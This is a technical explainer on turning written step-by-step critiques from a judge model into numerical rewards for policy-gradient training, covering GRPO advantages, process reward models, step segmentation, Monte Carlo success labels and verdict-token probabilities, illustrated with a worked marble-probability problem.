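# Turning written critiques of reasoning steps into numerical rewards for reinforcement learning

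## What policy-gradient training needs from a critique

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model, acting means writing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the set-up to two models: a policy, which is the model being trained, and a reward model, which scores what the policy writes. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can often do the scoring by comparing a final answer with a known one or running tests. The checker gives the whole solution one number, called the outcome reward, which is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not. The outcome reward does not assess the reasoning that led to the answer.

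A second language model, the judge, can go through a solution step by step and write a critique that analyzes the steps and gives short verdicts such as "correct" or "incorrect". A critique can name the line where a calculation went wrong and explain the mistake. But the usual algorithms for training reasoning models, which belong to the policy-gradient family, need numerical rewards. Somebody has to decide which number to take from the critique and which words of the solution it should apply to. Methods for doing this differ in how noisy the number is and which words they penalize for a mistake.

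### One problem and four solutions

In a small example problem, a box holds 16 red, 20 blue and 28 green marbles, and the policy must find the chance, in per cent, that a marble drawn at random is red. The answer is 25. The policy writes four solutions, which differ because its choice of words is partly random. The example assumes that all steps are equally long.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
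| 1 | 16 + 20 + 28 = 64 marbles | 20 + 28 = 48 are not red | 20 + 28 = 48 are not red | 16 + 20 + 28 = 64 marbles |
| 2 | Chance of red: 16/64 | 48 + 16 = 64 marbles | 48 + 16 = 54 marbles (error) | Chance of red: 16/64 |
| 3 | Divide both by 16: 1/4 | Chance of red: 16/64 | Chance of red: 16/54 | Cross out both sixes: 1/4 (error) |
| 4 | 1/4 is 25% | Divide both by 16: 1/5 (error) | Divide both by 2: 8/25 (error) | 1/4 is 25% |
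| 5 | | 1/5 is 20% | 8/25 is 32% | |
| Final answer | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Solution D reaches the right answer by an invalid method. Crossing out the shared digit happens to work for 16/64, but it would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. The table marks a step as an error only if it makes a new mistake, a convention that not everyone shares. Step 5 of B therefore counts as sound because it correctly converts 1/5 to 20 per cent, even though the 1/5 is wrong.

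### From reward to advantage

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far, and draws one. Training should raise the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might write. Nobody can list all those solutions. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the sum over all solutions into an average that a few samples can estimate:

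$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $x$ the problem, $y$ a sampled solution, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $\pi$ the policy. Each term $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make the token more likely, and the reward $R$ only multiplies that direction. $R$ must be a number, but because the formula doesn't use the derivative of $R$, that number can come from a string comparison, a person or a judge, regardless of how the scorer works internally.

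In the marble example, multiplying by the raw reward would push A and D up and leave B and C alone, because their reward is zero. The estimate would also vary a good deal from one set of samples to the next. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward expected on this problem, helps with both. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged, because a policy's probabilities sum to one and the gradients of their logarithms therefore average to zero. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

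Older methods trained another network, about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The policy samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, and the group's own mean reward serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

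The marble rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The standard deviation here has $G$ in its denominator, as in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026); code that uses $G-1$ would give advantages of ±0.87. Strictly speaking, a baseline should exclude the solution's own reward, which the group mean includes, but Bay and Yearick prove that including it only multiplies the centred reward by $(G-1)/G$. If all four solutions had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would give no update.

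Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to the division. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), keeps only the subtraction:

$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

The marble advantages become +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. Within a single group this changes only the size of the update, which the learning rate could offset, but across problems it changes how much weight each one gets. On a harder problem where one sample in eight succeeds, GRPO gives the success +2.65 and each failure −0.38, while Dr. GRPO gives +0.875 and −0.125. On an evenly split problem, GRPO gives ±1 and Dr. GRPO gives ±0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick quantified this bias using Big-Math, a set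 of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that the division raises the share of gradient weight on the extreme problems from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. It is less clear whether this does harm, because in their controlled run on 6,000 artificial problems, each reduced to a single adjustable success probability, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO also matters when the rewards are a judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives the four marble solutions 0.52, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.52. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so GRPO again returns +1, −1, −1 and +1, as if the scores had been 1 and 0. Dr. GRPO returns ±0.02. GRPO's rescaling helps if the differences of 0.04 reflect a real but weak preference, but if the solutions are equally good and the differences are noise in the judge, it amplifies the noise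 to a full-sized update.

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each solution, so a token in a long solution counts for less. In the marble group, each step of B has a weight of 1/5 and each step of A has a weight of 1/4. Long wrong solutions are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. Dr. GRPO also drops this averaging, and when Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model both ways, its wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. The advantages quoted for the marble problem do not include this length weighting.

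### What the advantage does to a token

A model's raw output at each position is a list of scores called logits, one per token, which it exponentiates and normalises into probabilities. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, write out what one gradient step does to them. If the policy drew token $y$, which had probability $p_y$, and the step size is $\eta$, then

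$$z_y \to z_y + \eta A\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_v \to z_v - \eta A\,p_v \ \text{ for every other token } v.$$

In step 4 of solution B, suppose the policy has just written "1/" and its probabilities for the next token are 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "5" and 0.1 for "3". It samples "5", and the advantage is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the logit of "5" falls by 0.07, while those of "4" and "3" rise by 0.06 and 0.01. The new probabilities are about 0.626 for "4", 0.275 for "5" and 0.099 for "3". With an advantage of +1, the probability of "5" would have risen from 0.30 to about 0.326.

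The negative advantage doesn't indicate which token should have replaced the "5". It lowers the probability of the "5", and the freed probability goes to the "4", which the policy already preferred and which in this case was correct. The "3" loses a little probability even though its logit rises, because the logit of the "4" rises more. The calculation also treats the logits as independently adjustable, but a real model shares its weights across all positions, so an update to one token's probability affects others. Practical versions of GRPO limit how far one batch can move a token's probability, and often penalize drift from a reference model, but the advantage stays the same.

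### One advantage for the whole solution

The −1 was appropriate for the "5", but it also applied to every other token of solution B, including the correct sum in step 2. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this must happen under an outcome reward. The only reward arrives at the end, so the total reward still to come is the same at every token. The baseline is the same for the whole group, so the difference between the two cannot depend on the token's position. GRPO with an outcome reward can therefore distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but within a solution it gives the decisive step and the filler the same signal.

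The four marble solutions have 18 steps in total, 14 sound and 4 wrong. Seven sound steps (four in B, three in C) receive −1, and one wrong step (in D) receives +1, so training pushes the probabilities of 8 of the 18 steps in the wrong direction.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, counted misdirected steps in real solutions. They sampled 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had each step judged separately. They found that 18.2 per cent of steps were wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9 per cent were correct in solutions with a wrong answer. Together these make 1,972 misdirected steps out of 5,180, or 38 per cent. The labels are not perfect, since 18 solutions with a wrong answer had no step marked wrong, which suggests a missed error or a misread answer, but these are too few to change the overall result.

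Some of these misdirected steps do more damage than others. The harm to sound steps in failed solutions is mostly variance. In the marble group, the harmless habit of adding blue and green first occurs only in B and C, so this one update makes the habit less likely. Over many samples it would also appear in successful solutions, and the increases and decreases in its probability would cancel, but training needs more samples to identify the steps that mattered. In step 3 of D, however, crossing out the sixes leads to 25 per cent every time, so more sampling on this problem only reinforces it. It will become less likely only if it gives wrong answers on other problems in the training set.

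Solutions like D are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models and had experts with doctoral-level mathematics find the earliest error in each solution. Of the solutions with a right final answer, 3.5 per cent contained a faulty step on grade-school problems (GSM8K), compared with 51.8 per cent on the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may make fewer such errors on the same problems, but the share of these solutions with a faulty step rose with difficulty for every model tested.

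Policy-gradient training can use rewards given during a solution as well as at the end. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish outcome-level rewards, which are assigned to the last token of a solution, from step-level rewards, assigned to the last token of each step, and token-level rewards, assigned to every token. *DeepSeekMath* already included a step-level version of GRPO. Step-level rewards require a way to score each step, and a critique can provide the basis for that score.

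### Two kinds of process reward model

A process reward model, or PRM, scores the steps of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main designs. A discriminative PRM reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on labeled steps, and it gives the same text the same score every time. A generative PRM first writes a critique and then derives the score from it. Writing the critique takes computation and involves chance, so a second critique of the same step may reach a different verdict. But the model can redo a calculation before it gives a score, and a person can read why a step lost marks. A general language model can also serve as a generative PRM with only a prompt.

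In late 2024, existing open PRMs did worse on *ProcessBench* than prompted general models on problems from outside GSM8K and MATH. This is some evidence for critiques, but Zheng and colleagues also trained a discriminative PRM on human step labels, and it too beat the existing PRMs, so part of the gap came from the training data rather than the design.

Here is what a judge might write about solution B:

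> Step 1. 20 + 28 is 48. Correct.
>
> Step 2. 48 + 16 is 64. Correct.
>
> Step 3. 16 of the 64 marbles are red, so the fraction is 16/64. Correct.
>
> Step 4. 64 divided by 16 is 4, so the fraction reduces to 1/4, not 1/5. Incorrect.
>
> Step 5. Given 1/5, the conversion to 20 per cent is right. Correct.

A discriminative PRM would have output a score for each of the five steps, but a critique has to be converted into numbers. There are four main ways to do this. The first is to use the probability that the judge gave to the token "correct" when stating its verdict, which for step 4 might be 0.1. The second is to score the solution by the position of its first error, here step 4 of 5. The third is to give each step its own mark, here 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The fourth is to sample several critiques and combine them, so that step 4 gets 0.3 if three critiques in ten call it correct.

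### Measuring a judge

Whichever number one takes, it is only as good as the judge, and four measures of a judge recur in this field.

*ProcessBench* tests whether a judge can name the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, or state that there is none. Zheng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on erroneous solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, and call this score F1. Suppose a judge answers "none" for A, step 4 for B, step 4 for C and "none" for D. Only A is free of errors, so the accuracy on correct solutions is 1 out of 1. The accuracy on erroneous solutions is 1 out of 3, because the judge missed the earlier error in C and the error in D's third step, which counts even though D's final answer is right. The harmonic mean is 2 × 1 × ⅓ ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 0.5. A judge that always answered "none" would score 0, because the harmonic mean is zero when either accuracy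 is zero.

The other three measures apply to judges that output probabilities. For example, a judge might score 20 steps, giving ten of them a 0.9 probability of being sound and the other ten a 0.3 probability. Of the first ten, seven are sound, and of the other ten, three are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. Real scores take many values, so the result also depends on how narrow the groups are.

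The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability that a step is sound and the outcome, which is 1 for a sound step and 0 for a wrong one. A probability of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the step is sound and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average over the 20 steps is 0.23, and lower is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sound step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here, 49 of the 100 possible pairs are in the right order and 42 are tied, so the AUROC is 0.70. Random guessing gives 0.5.

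Calibration alone is weak evidence that a judge's scores will work as a reward. A judge that answered 0.5 for each of these 20 steps, half of which are sound, would have an ECE of zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5 and its Brier score 0.25, only slightly worse than the 0.23 above. But its scores would be useless as a reward, because identical scores make every advantage zero.

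## Dividing the solution into steps and defining a correct step

The marble solutions came with numbered steps and a convention for marking them. Real solutions come as running text, so whoever designs the reward has to decide where each step begins and ends and what makes a step correct. Either decision can change the rewards, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Where a step ends

The usual method starts a new step at every blank line. This takes no extra work, but blank lines reflect formatting more than reasoning. Some of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected for *ProcessBench* used blank lines so often that many steps were incomplete fragments, while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. The researchers deleted all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones before the experts saw the solutions.

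*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested how well blank lines divide reasoning into steps. Three language models voted on whether the reasoning moved on to something new at 200 blank lines in each of two datasets. They judged that it did at 33.5 per cent of the blank lines in one dataset and 28.0 per cent in the other, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 per cent at points inside a step. Dividing at blank lines therefore seldom leaves two thoughts in one step, but about two times in three it splits a single thought.

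An incomplete step is hard to judge. If a blank line followed "Divide both by 16:" in solution B, the judge would get one step with no claim to check and another that consists of "1/5". A step that is too long can mix correct and incorrect work. If B's steps 3 and 4 formed a single step, the correct fraction 16/64 would lose its credit because of the error in the division.

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the policy to mark the boundaries of its own steps so that a judge could assess each step on its own. They sampled solutions, kept correct ones, and had a larger model divide them into steps by three rules: a step serves one purpose, its lines form a continuous argument, and a new step begins when the work enters a new phase, such as checking an answer after solving for it. They discarded any division that altered the text and fine-tuned the policy on the rest.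 The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 9.9 to 6.8 for one with 7 billion. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 44.2 to 44.7 per cent for the smaller model and stayed at 73.3 per cent for the larger.

Judges also learned better from the new steps, at least when trained by reinforcement learning. The 1.5B judge's average on *ProcessBench* rose from 32.4 to 36.1 under one labeling rule and from 31.0 to 36.2 under another. Judges trained by supervised fine-tuning scored about the same with either kind of step.

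The problem is worse for models that reason at length before answering. Xiong and colleagues note that splitting at blank lines divides the output of most such open models into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. They expected self-segmentation to help there but lacked the computing resources to try it. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to long reasoning. They had a language model re-divide about 2,000 long solutions and fine-tuned a 7B model to write in that form.

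Some ways of dividing a solution into steps take less work. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began each solution with "Step 1:" and let the policy continue the numbering. *RREDCoT* (2026) proposes cutting the solution at line breaks, then merging the neighboring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until a set number of pieces remains. Entropy here measures how unsure the policy was about its next token. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the methods in use and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

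The policy writes the markers that separate steps, so training can change how often they appear. *ExpRL* (2026) used three hash signs, which the starting model already wrote between steps. After training with step-level rewards, many solutions contained one marker or none, which left few places to attach a reward. The paper attributes this mainly to length clipping, since a run without it on a related model kept a broad spread of step counts. Whatever the cause, it helps to log the number of steps per solution during training, especially since the policy can also pad its solutions with extra steps.

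### Four meanings of "correct"

With the boundaries in place, the claim that a step is correct can still mean four different things:

- the step contains no error of its own;
- the solution so far contains no error;
- the policy is still likely to reach the right answer;
- the step raised the chance of reaching it.

The table applies these to solution B. The chances of success are invented, and the policy starts with a chance of 0.5.

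| Step of B | No error of its own | No error so far | Chance of success after the step | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20 + 28 = 48 are not red | yes | yes | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2. 48 + 16 = 64 marbles | yes | yes | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| 3. Chance of red: 16/64 | yes | yes | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 4. Divide both by 16: 1/5 | no | no | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| 5. 1/5 is 20% | yes | no | 0 | −0.125 |

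Step 5 counted as sound under the convention for the marble table, but it is incorrect in every sense except the first. Step 1 shows a different conflict, because its arithmetic is sound but adding only the blue and green marbles is an indirect approach that allows a mistake like the one in C, and here it lowers the chance of success.

People who label steps by hand disagree mostly about how to label the steps after an error. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of those steps ambiguous, so the task in *ProcessBench* is to find only the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the question by labeling prefixes, which consist of the problem and the steps so far. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too. In *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of model-written solutions to olympiad problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) mark a step as wrong if it contains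 a mistake or derives from one. Under their rule, B's step 5 is wrong, but a later step that didn't use the 1/5 could still be marked correct.

The choice matters most for policies that correct themselves. Suppose B had continued: "Check: 64 divided by 16 is 4, so the fraction is 1/4, which is 25%." A prefix label would stay negative, and the correction would get no reward. Yang and colleagues instead count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. They also tested existing PRMs on solutions with right answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98 per cent of the solutions without errors but 88 per cent of those that made an error and then corrected it. Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 79 and 27 per cent. Part of this gap comes from how the PRMs define a correct solution, since a PRM trained to flag any error should also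 flag corrected ones. Used as a reward, though, such a PRM would discourage solutions in which the policy corrects its own mistakes.

### Estimating the chance of success

The chance of success has to be estimated because it doesn't appear in the text of a solution. The standard method, which goes back to *Math-Shepherd* (2023), is Monte Carlo sampling. A model called the completer finishes the solution $M$ times from the end of step $i$, and the estimate is based on how often the answer is right.

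$$\hat Q_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r\big(x, a_{1:i}, c^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $a_{1:i}$ the first $i$ steps, $c^{(j)}$ the $j$-th sampled continuation and $r$ the outcome reward. If 2 of 16 continuations from step 4 of B correct the slip and reach 25, then $\hat Q_4$ is 0.125.

Xiong and colleagues use these estimates, with $M = 16$ and the policy as its own completer, to label steps for training a judge. The judge writes a critique of a step, ends with a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. They compare three ways to turn the estimates into labels. The absolute rule labels a step positive if any continuation succeeds:

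$$\hat Q_i > 0$$

The ratio rule compares the estimate with the one before the step:

$$\hat Q_i / \hat Q_{i-1} > \gamma$$

The relative-effective rule adds the change in success of a stronger policy $\mu$, which makes $n$ attempts and keeps the best:

$$\hat Q_i + \alpha\big(\hat Q^{\mu}_i - \hat Q^{\mu}_{i-1}\big) > 0, \qquad \hat Q^{\mu}_i = 1-(1-\hat Q_i)^n$$

A step that fails the chosen test gets a negative label. For the relative-effective rule, the paper writes the negative case as a sum of exactly zero, but sums below zero must also count as negative. For the 7B model, the settings were $\gamma = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $n = 4$. The next table applies these settings to the invented chances for B and also gives the scores of the 7B judges trained on each kind of label.

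| Rule | Labels for steps 1 to 5 of B | *ProcessBench* average of the 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | + + + + − | 53.8 |
| Relative-effective | + + + − − | 61.9 |
| Ratio | + + + − − | 60.5 |

The absolute rule accepts the wrong step 4 because the policy occasionally recovers from it. The ratio for that step is 0.125/0.875, or 0.14, far below the threshold, and the relative-effective sum is 0.125 − 0.8 × 0.586, or −0.34. When success is almost certain before a step, this sum turns negative only if the step lowers the chance of success below about a quarter, so it flags large drops but not small ones.

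The relative rules did better at 7B but had no clear advantage at 1.5B, where the judges scored 36.1 with absolute labels, 34.8 with relative-effective labels and 36.2 with ratios. Among discriminative judges, the ratio rule did worse than the absolute rule at both sizes. The scores are not strictly comparable with other *ProcessBench* results, because Xiong and colleagues group solutions by whether the final answer is right, rather than by whether the solution contains an error, when they take the harmonic mean.

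Because the threshold is below 1, a step can pass even if it somewhat lowers the chance of success. Zhao and colleagues, who had earlier used the same ratio with a threshold of 0.8, tried requiring an increase and got unsatisfactory results, plausibly because many sound steps, such as writing down 16/64, hardly change the chance of success. The exact threshold still affects which steps count as correct. B's step 1 has a ratio of 0.75, so it passes at 0.7 but fails at 0.8, the value that Xiong and colleagues chose for their 1.5B model.

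The ratio also needs a special case when the previous estimate is zero. Zhao and colleagues set the estimates for all later steps to zero. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies a relative rule to reasoning about software tests, uses an absolute threshold of 0.5 in this case. A manual check of 450 step labels for that paper led to 46 corrections.

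Some label noise comes from the small number of samples. If a step leaves a true success rate of 0.5 unchanged, two independent estimates from 16 samples each will still differ enough for the ratio rule at 0.7 to reject the step about 17 per cent of the time. The absolute rule, by contrast, becomes more lenient with more samples. A prefix with a true success rate of 5 per cent gets a positive label 56 per cent of the time with 16 samples and 96 per cent with 64. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the related result that, under this rule, the positive labels that rest on few successful continuations are the least reliable.

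Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Labeling 40,000 problems took Xiong and colleagues about 14 days on eight A100 processors with the 7B model, and Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 A100 hours on nearly a million steps. Dividing solutions into fewer steps directly reduces the compute needed.

### Why the judge needs balanced labels

Success-based labels tend to be positive. For the 1.5B model, the absolute rule labeled 70.2 per cent of steps positive, and the ratio rule 56.5 per cent. A judge that always answered "positive" would therefore earn an average reward of 0.70 or 0.57 without evaluating the steps. Xiong and colleagues train the judge with GRPO on four critiques per step, so once all four verdicts agree, the advantages are zero and that step can no longer correct a bias toward "positive".

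They drop examples from the larger class until the two classes are the same size, which lowers the average reward for a constant answer to 0.5. Without balancing, the 7B judge's average under the ratio rule fell from 60.5 to 47.9. The judge approved too readily, so on the MATH part of the benchmark its accuracy dropped from 62.6 to 41.6 per cent on solutions with wrong answers and rose from 72.6 to 80.2 per cent on those with right answers. The averages under the other two rules fell in the same way, by between 12 and 14 points. The drawback of balancing is that the judge is wrong more often about solutions with right answers.

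### Sound reasoning or likely success

The literature uses "PRM" both for models that detect errors and for models that forecast success, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. Researchers disagree about whether to reward a step for being free of errors or for being likely to lead to success.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should help the policy find more right answers, and that it may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps along the way. They reward the change in the chance of success rather than its level, because the level also credits a step for what came before it. In one of their examples, rewarding the level would give a higher score to a step that lowers the chance by 0.05 from a promising position than to a step that raises it by 0.20 from a poor one.

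They also argue that the change in success should be measured with a different model from the policy, because adding the policy's own change gives the same gradient as the outcome reward alone. A very strong model can solve the problem from almost any prefix and a very weak one from almost none, so neither separates good steps from bad. A model of intermediate strength works better, such as the best of several attempts by the policy, which is the source of the $\mu$ in the relative-effective rule. On Gemma 2 models, rewards of this kind gave more than 6 per cent higher accuracy than outcome reward models and made training five to six times as sample-efficient.

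Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They argue that whether a step is correct is already settled once the policy has written it, and that predicting success is the job of a value model. They trained discriminative PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on *ProcessBench* and on picking the best of eight solutions, where only the final answer counts.

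| Source of step labels | Solutions | *ProcessBench* average | Accuracy of the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human experts | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The ranking of the labels reverses between the two tests, although the differences in the last column are small. *ProcessBench* is scored against human judgments of error and the best-of-eight test against the final answer, so each kind of label does best on the test that defines correctness the same way. The *ProcessBench* column shows that Monte Carlo labels are a poor substitute for error labels, but it can't show that errors are the right thing to reward.

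The dispute matters in practice for Solution D, whose invalid cancellation still leads to the right answer. Every success-based measure would reward that step, just as the outcome reward did. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on *ProcessBench* solutions of this kind, with a right answer and a faulty step. A PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in 3.8 per cent of them, while the same base model trained on human labels found it in 38.2 per cent. A builder who pays for critiques to catch solutions like D should not train the judge on Monte Carlo labels alone.

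Monte Carlo labels also depend on which model completes the solution. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels from four completers with the human labels in *ProcessBench*. When a completer could seldom solve a problem, it often failed even from a correct prefix, so its labels put the first error too early. Stronger completers corrected mistakes in the prefix, so their labels put the first error too late, as in B, where the absolute rule moves it from step 4 to step 5. Yang and colleagues found that two completers agreed on only 79 per cent of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. In a small check on 50 problems, *Athena* (2025) reports that labels were 78.2 per cent accurate with a weak completer, 83.4 per cent with a strong one and 94.1 per cent where the two agreed.

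Raising the threshold for a positive label does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues tried absolute thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as the threshold rose. A high absolute threshold rejects sound steps when the problem is hard, while a ratio adjusts for difficulty by comparing each prefix with the one before. Ding and colleagues make a similar correction by dividing each estimate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1.

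Zhang and colleagues prefer to combine the two kinds of evidence, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agree on where the first error is. About 40 per cent of the data survived, and a PRM trained on it roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Zhao and colleagues, who want a positive step to be both correct and useful, discarded about 51 per cent with a similar filter. Such filters remove solutions like D when the judge spots the bad cancellation, because its verdict then disagrees with the Monte Carlo labels. The 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues released was trained on filtered labels but still found the error in 53.9 per cent of the right-answer cases, so it seems to have learned to recognize errors from other solutions.

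The meaning of a step score also limits how the scores can be combined into one for the whole solution. If each score is the chance that one step is free of error, their product is a reasonable score for the solution. If each is the chance of eventual success, it already accounts for later steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt several times. For example, if the chances after the four steps of solution A were 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the product would be 0.43 even though the solution is certainly right. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked best for the others.

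When the reward comes from written critiques, it is more natural to define a correct step as one without errors. A judge can check a division by reading it, but it can only guess how often the policy would have recovered from a mistake. Monte Carlo estimates also need a final answer to compare with, which proofs lack. Even StepWiser, whose training labels record success, prompts the judge to check whether a step contains explicit errors. A judge's prompt should also specify how to mark a valid step that builds on an earlier mistake, like step 5 of B. Otherwise, two critiques of the same solution may follow different conventions.

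## Reading the probability of the verdict token

The critique of step 4 of solution B ends with the word "Incorrect", but the judge also assigned some probability to "Correct" at that position. The simplest reward would turn the word "Incorrect" into a 0. Using the probability of "Correct" instead gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the judge doesn't need to generate any more text.

### The procedure

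The judge gets the problem, the solution and an instruction to end its critique of a step with one of two fixed words. It writes the critique and stops just before the verdict. The builder reads the log-probabilities of the two words at that position, $\ell_c$ for "correct" and $\ell_i$ for "incorrect", and normalizes over the two:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+p(\text{incorrect})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_c-\ell_i)}}$$

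Suppose the log-probabilities for step 4 are −2.41 for "correct" and −0.21 for "incorrect". Exponentiating them gives probabilities of 0.09 and 0.81, which add up to 0.90 because the remaining 0.10 is on other tokens. The score is the probability of "correct" divided by this sum, or 0.09/0.90 = 0.1.

The log-probabilities should come from the model at temperature 1. Temperature is a sampling setting that divides the logits, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference between the two verdict tokens' log-probabilities and changes a probability of 0.1 to 0.012.

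A critique can contain several verdicts. In one format that *ScalePRM* (2025) describes, the judge writes a rationale and a verdict for each step, then a final "Yes" or "No" for the solution. B has five steps, so its critique would contain six verdicts, each with a probability to read. The first five probabilities can serve as step rewards and the last as a reward for the whole solution.

### GenRM

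The method goes back to Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, who called their judge GenRM. Its simplest version, the direct verifier, writes no critique. It reads a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Training uses the ordinary next-token objective on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The model learns to write "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after a wrong one. The formula doesn't normalize over these two words, but that should matter little for a model that has learned to answer only with them.

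The second version reasons first. An instruction $I_{\text{CoT}}$, "Let's verify step by step", leads the judge to write a critique $v$, and the question about the answer comes after it:

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

Because $v$ is a random sample, so is the score. For most of their results, the researchers averaged it over 32 critiques.

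This version must be trained on written critiques. Keeping only generated critiques that reached the right verdict was not enough, since a guess is right half the time. The researchers therefore gave a reference solution to the model that wrote the training critiques, which made errors easier to find. They left the reference out when they trained the judge.

They tested the scores by best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several solutions. Selecting with the reasoning version raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent. On the harder MATH problems, the share rose from 28 to 44.6 per cent, although this version had trained only on grade-school mathematics. The direct verifier did about as well as a discriminative model or slightly better, while the reasoning version did clearly better than both. Most of the gain therefore comes from the critique rather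 than from replacing a score output with the probability of a word.

One GSM8K problem shows how a critique can help catch an error. Two streaming services cost $10 each, but the solution overlooked the word "each". The discriminative model scored the solution 0.999. GenRM's critique pointed out the missing $10, and GenRM's averaged score for the solution was 0.0015.

GenRM scores whole solutions, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues left its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

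### ThinkPRM

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a similar judge, ThinkPRM, from models that reason at length. ThinkPRM goes through a solution step by step, often rechecking its work, and marks each step as correct or incorrect. To get a score, they let it write up to 8,192 tokens, append the question "Is the solution correct?", and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

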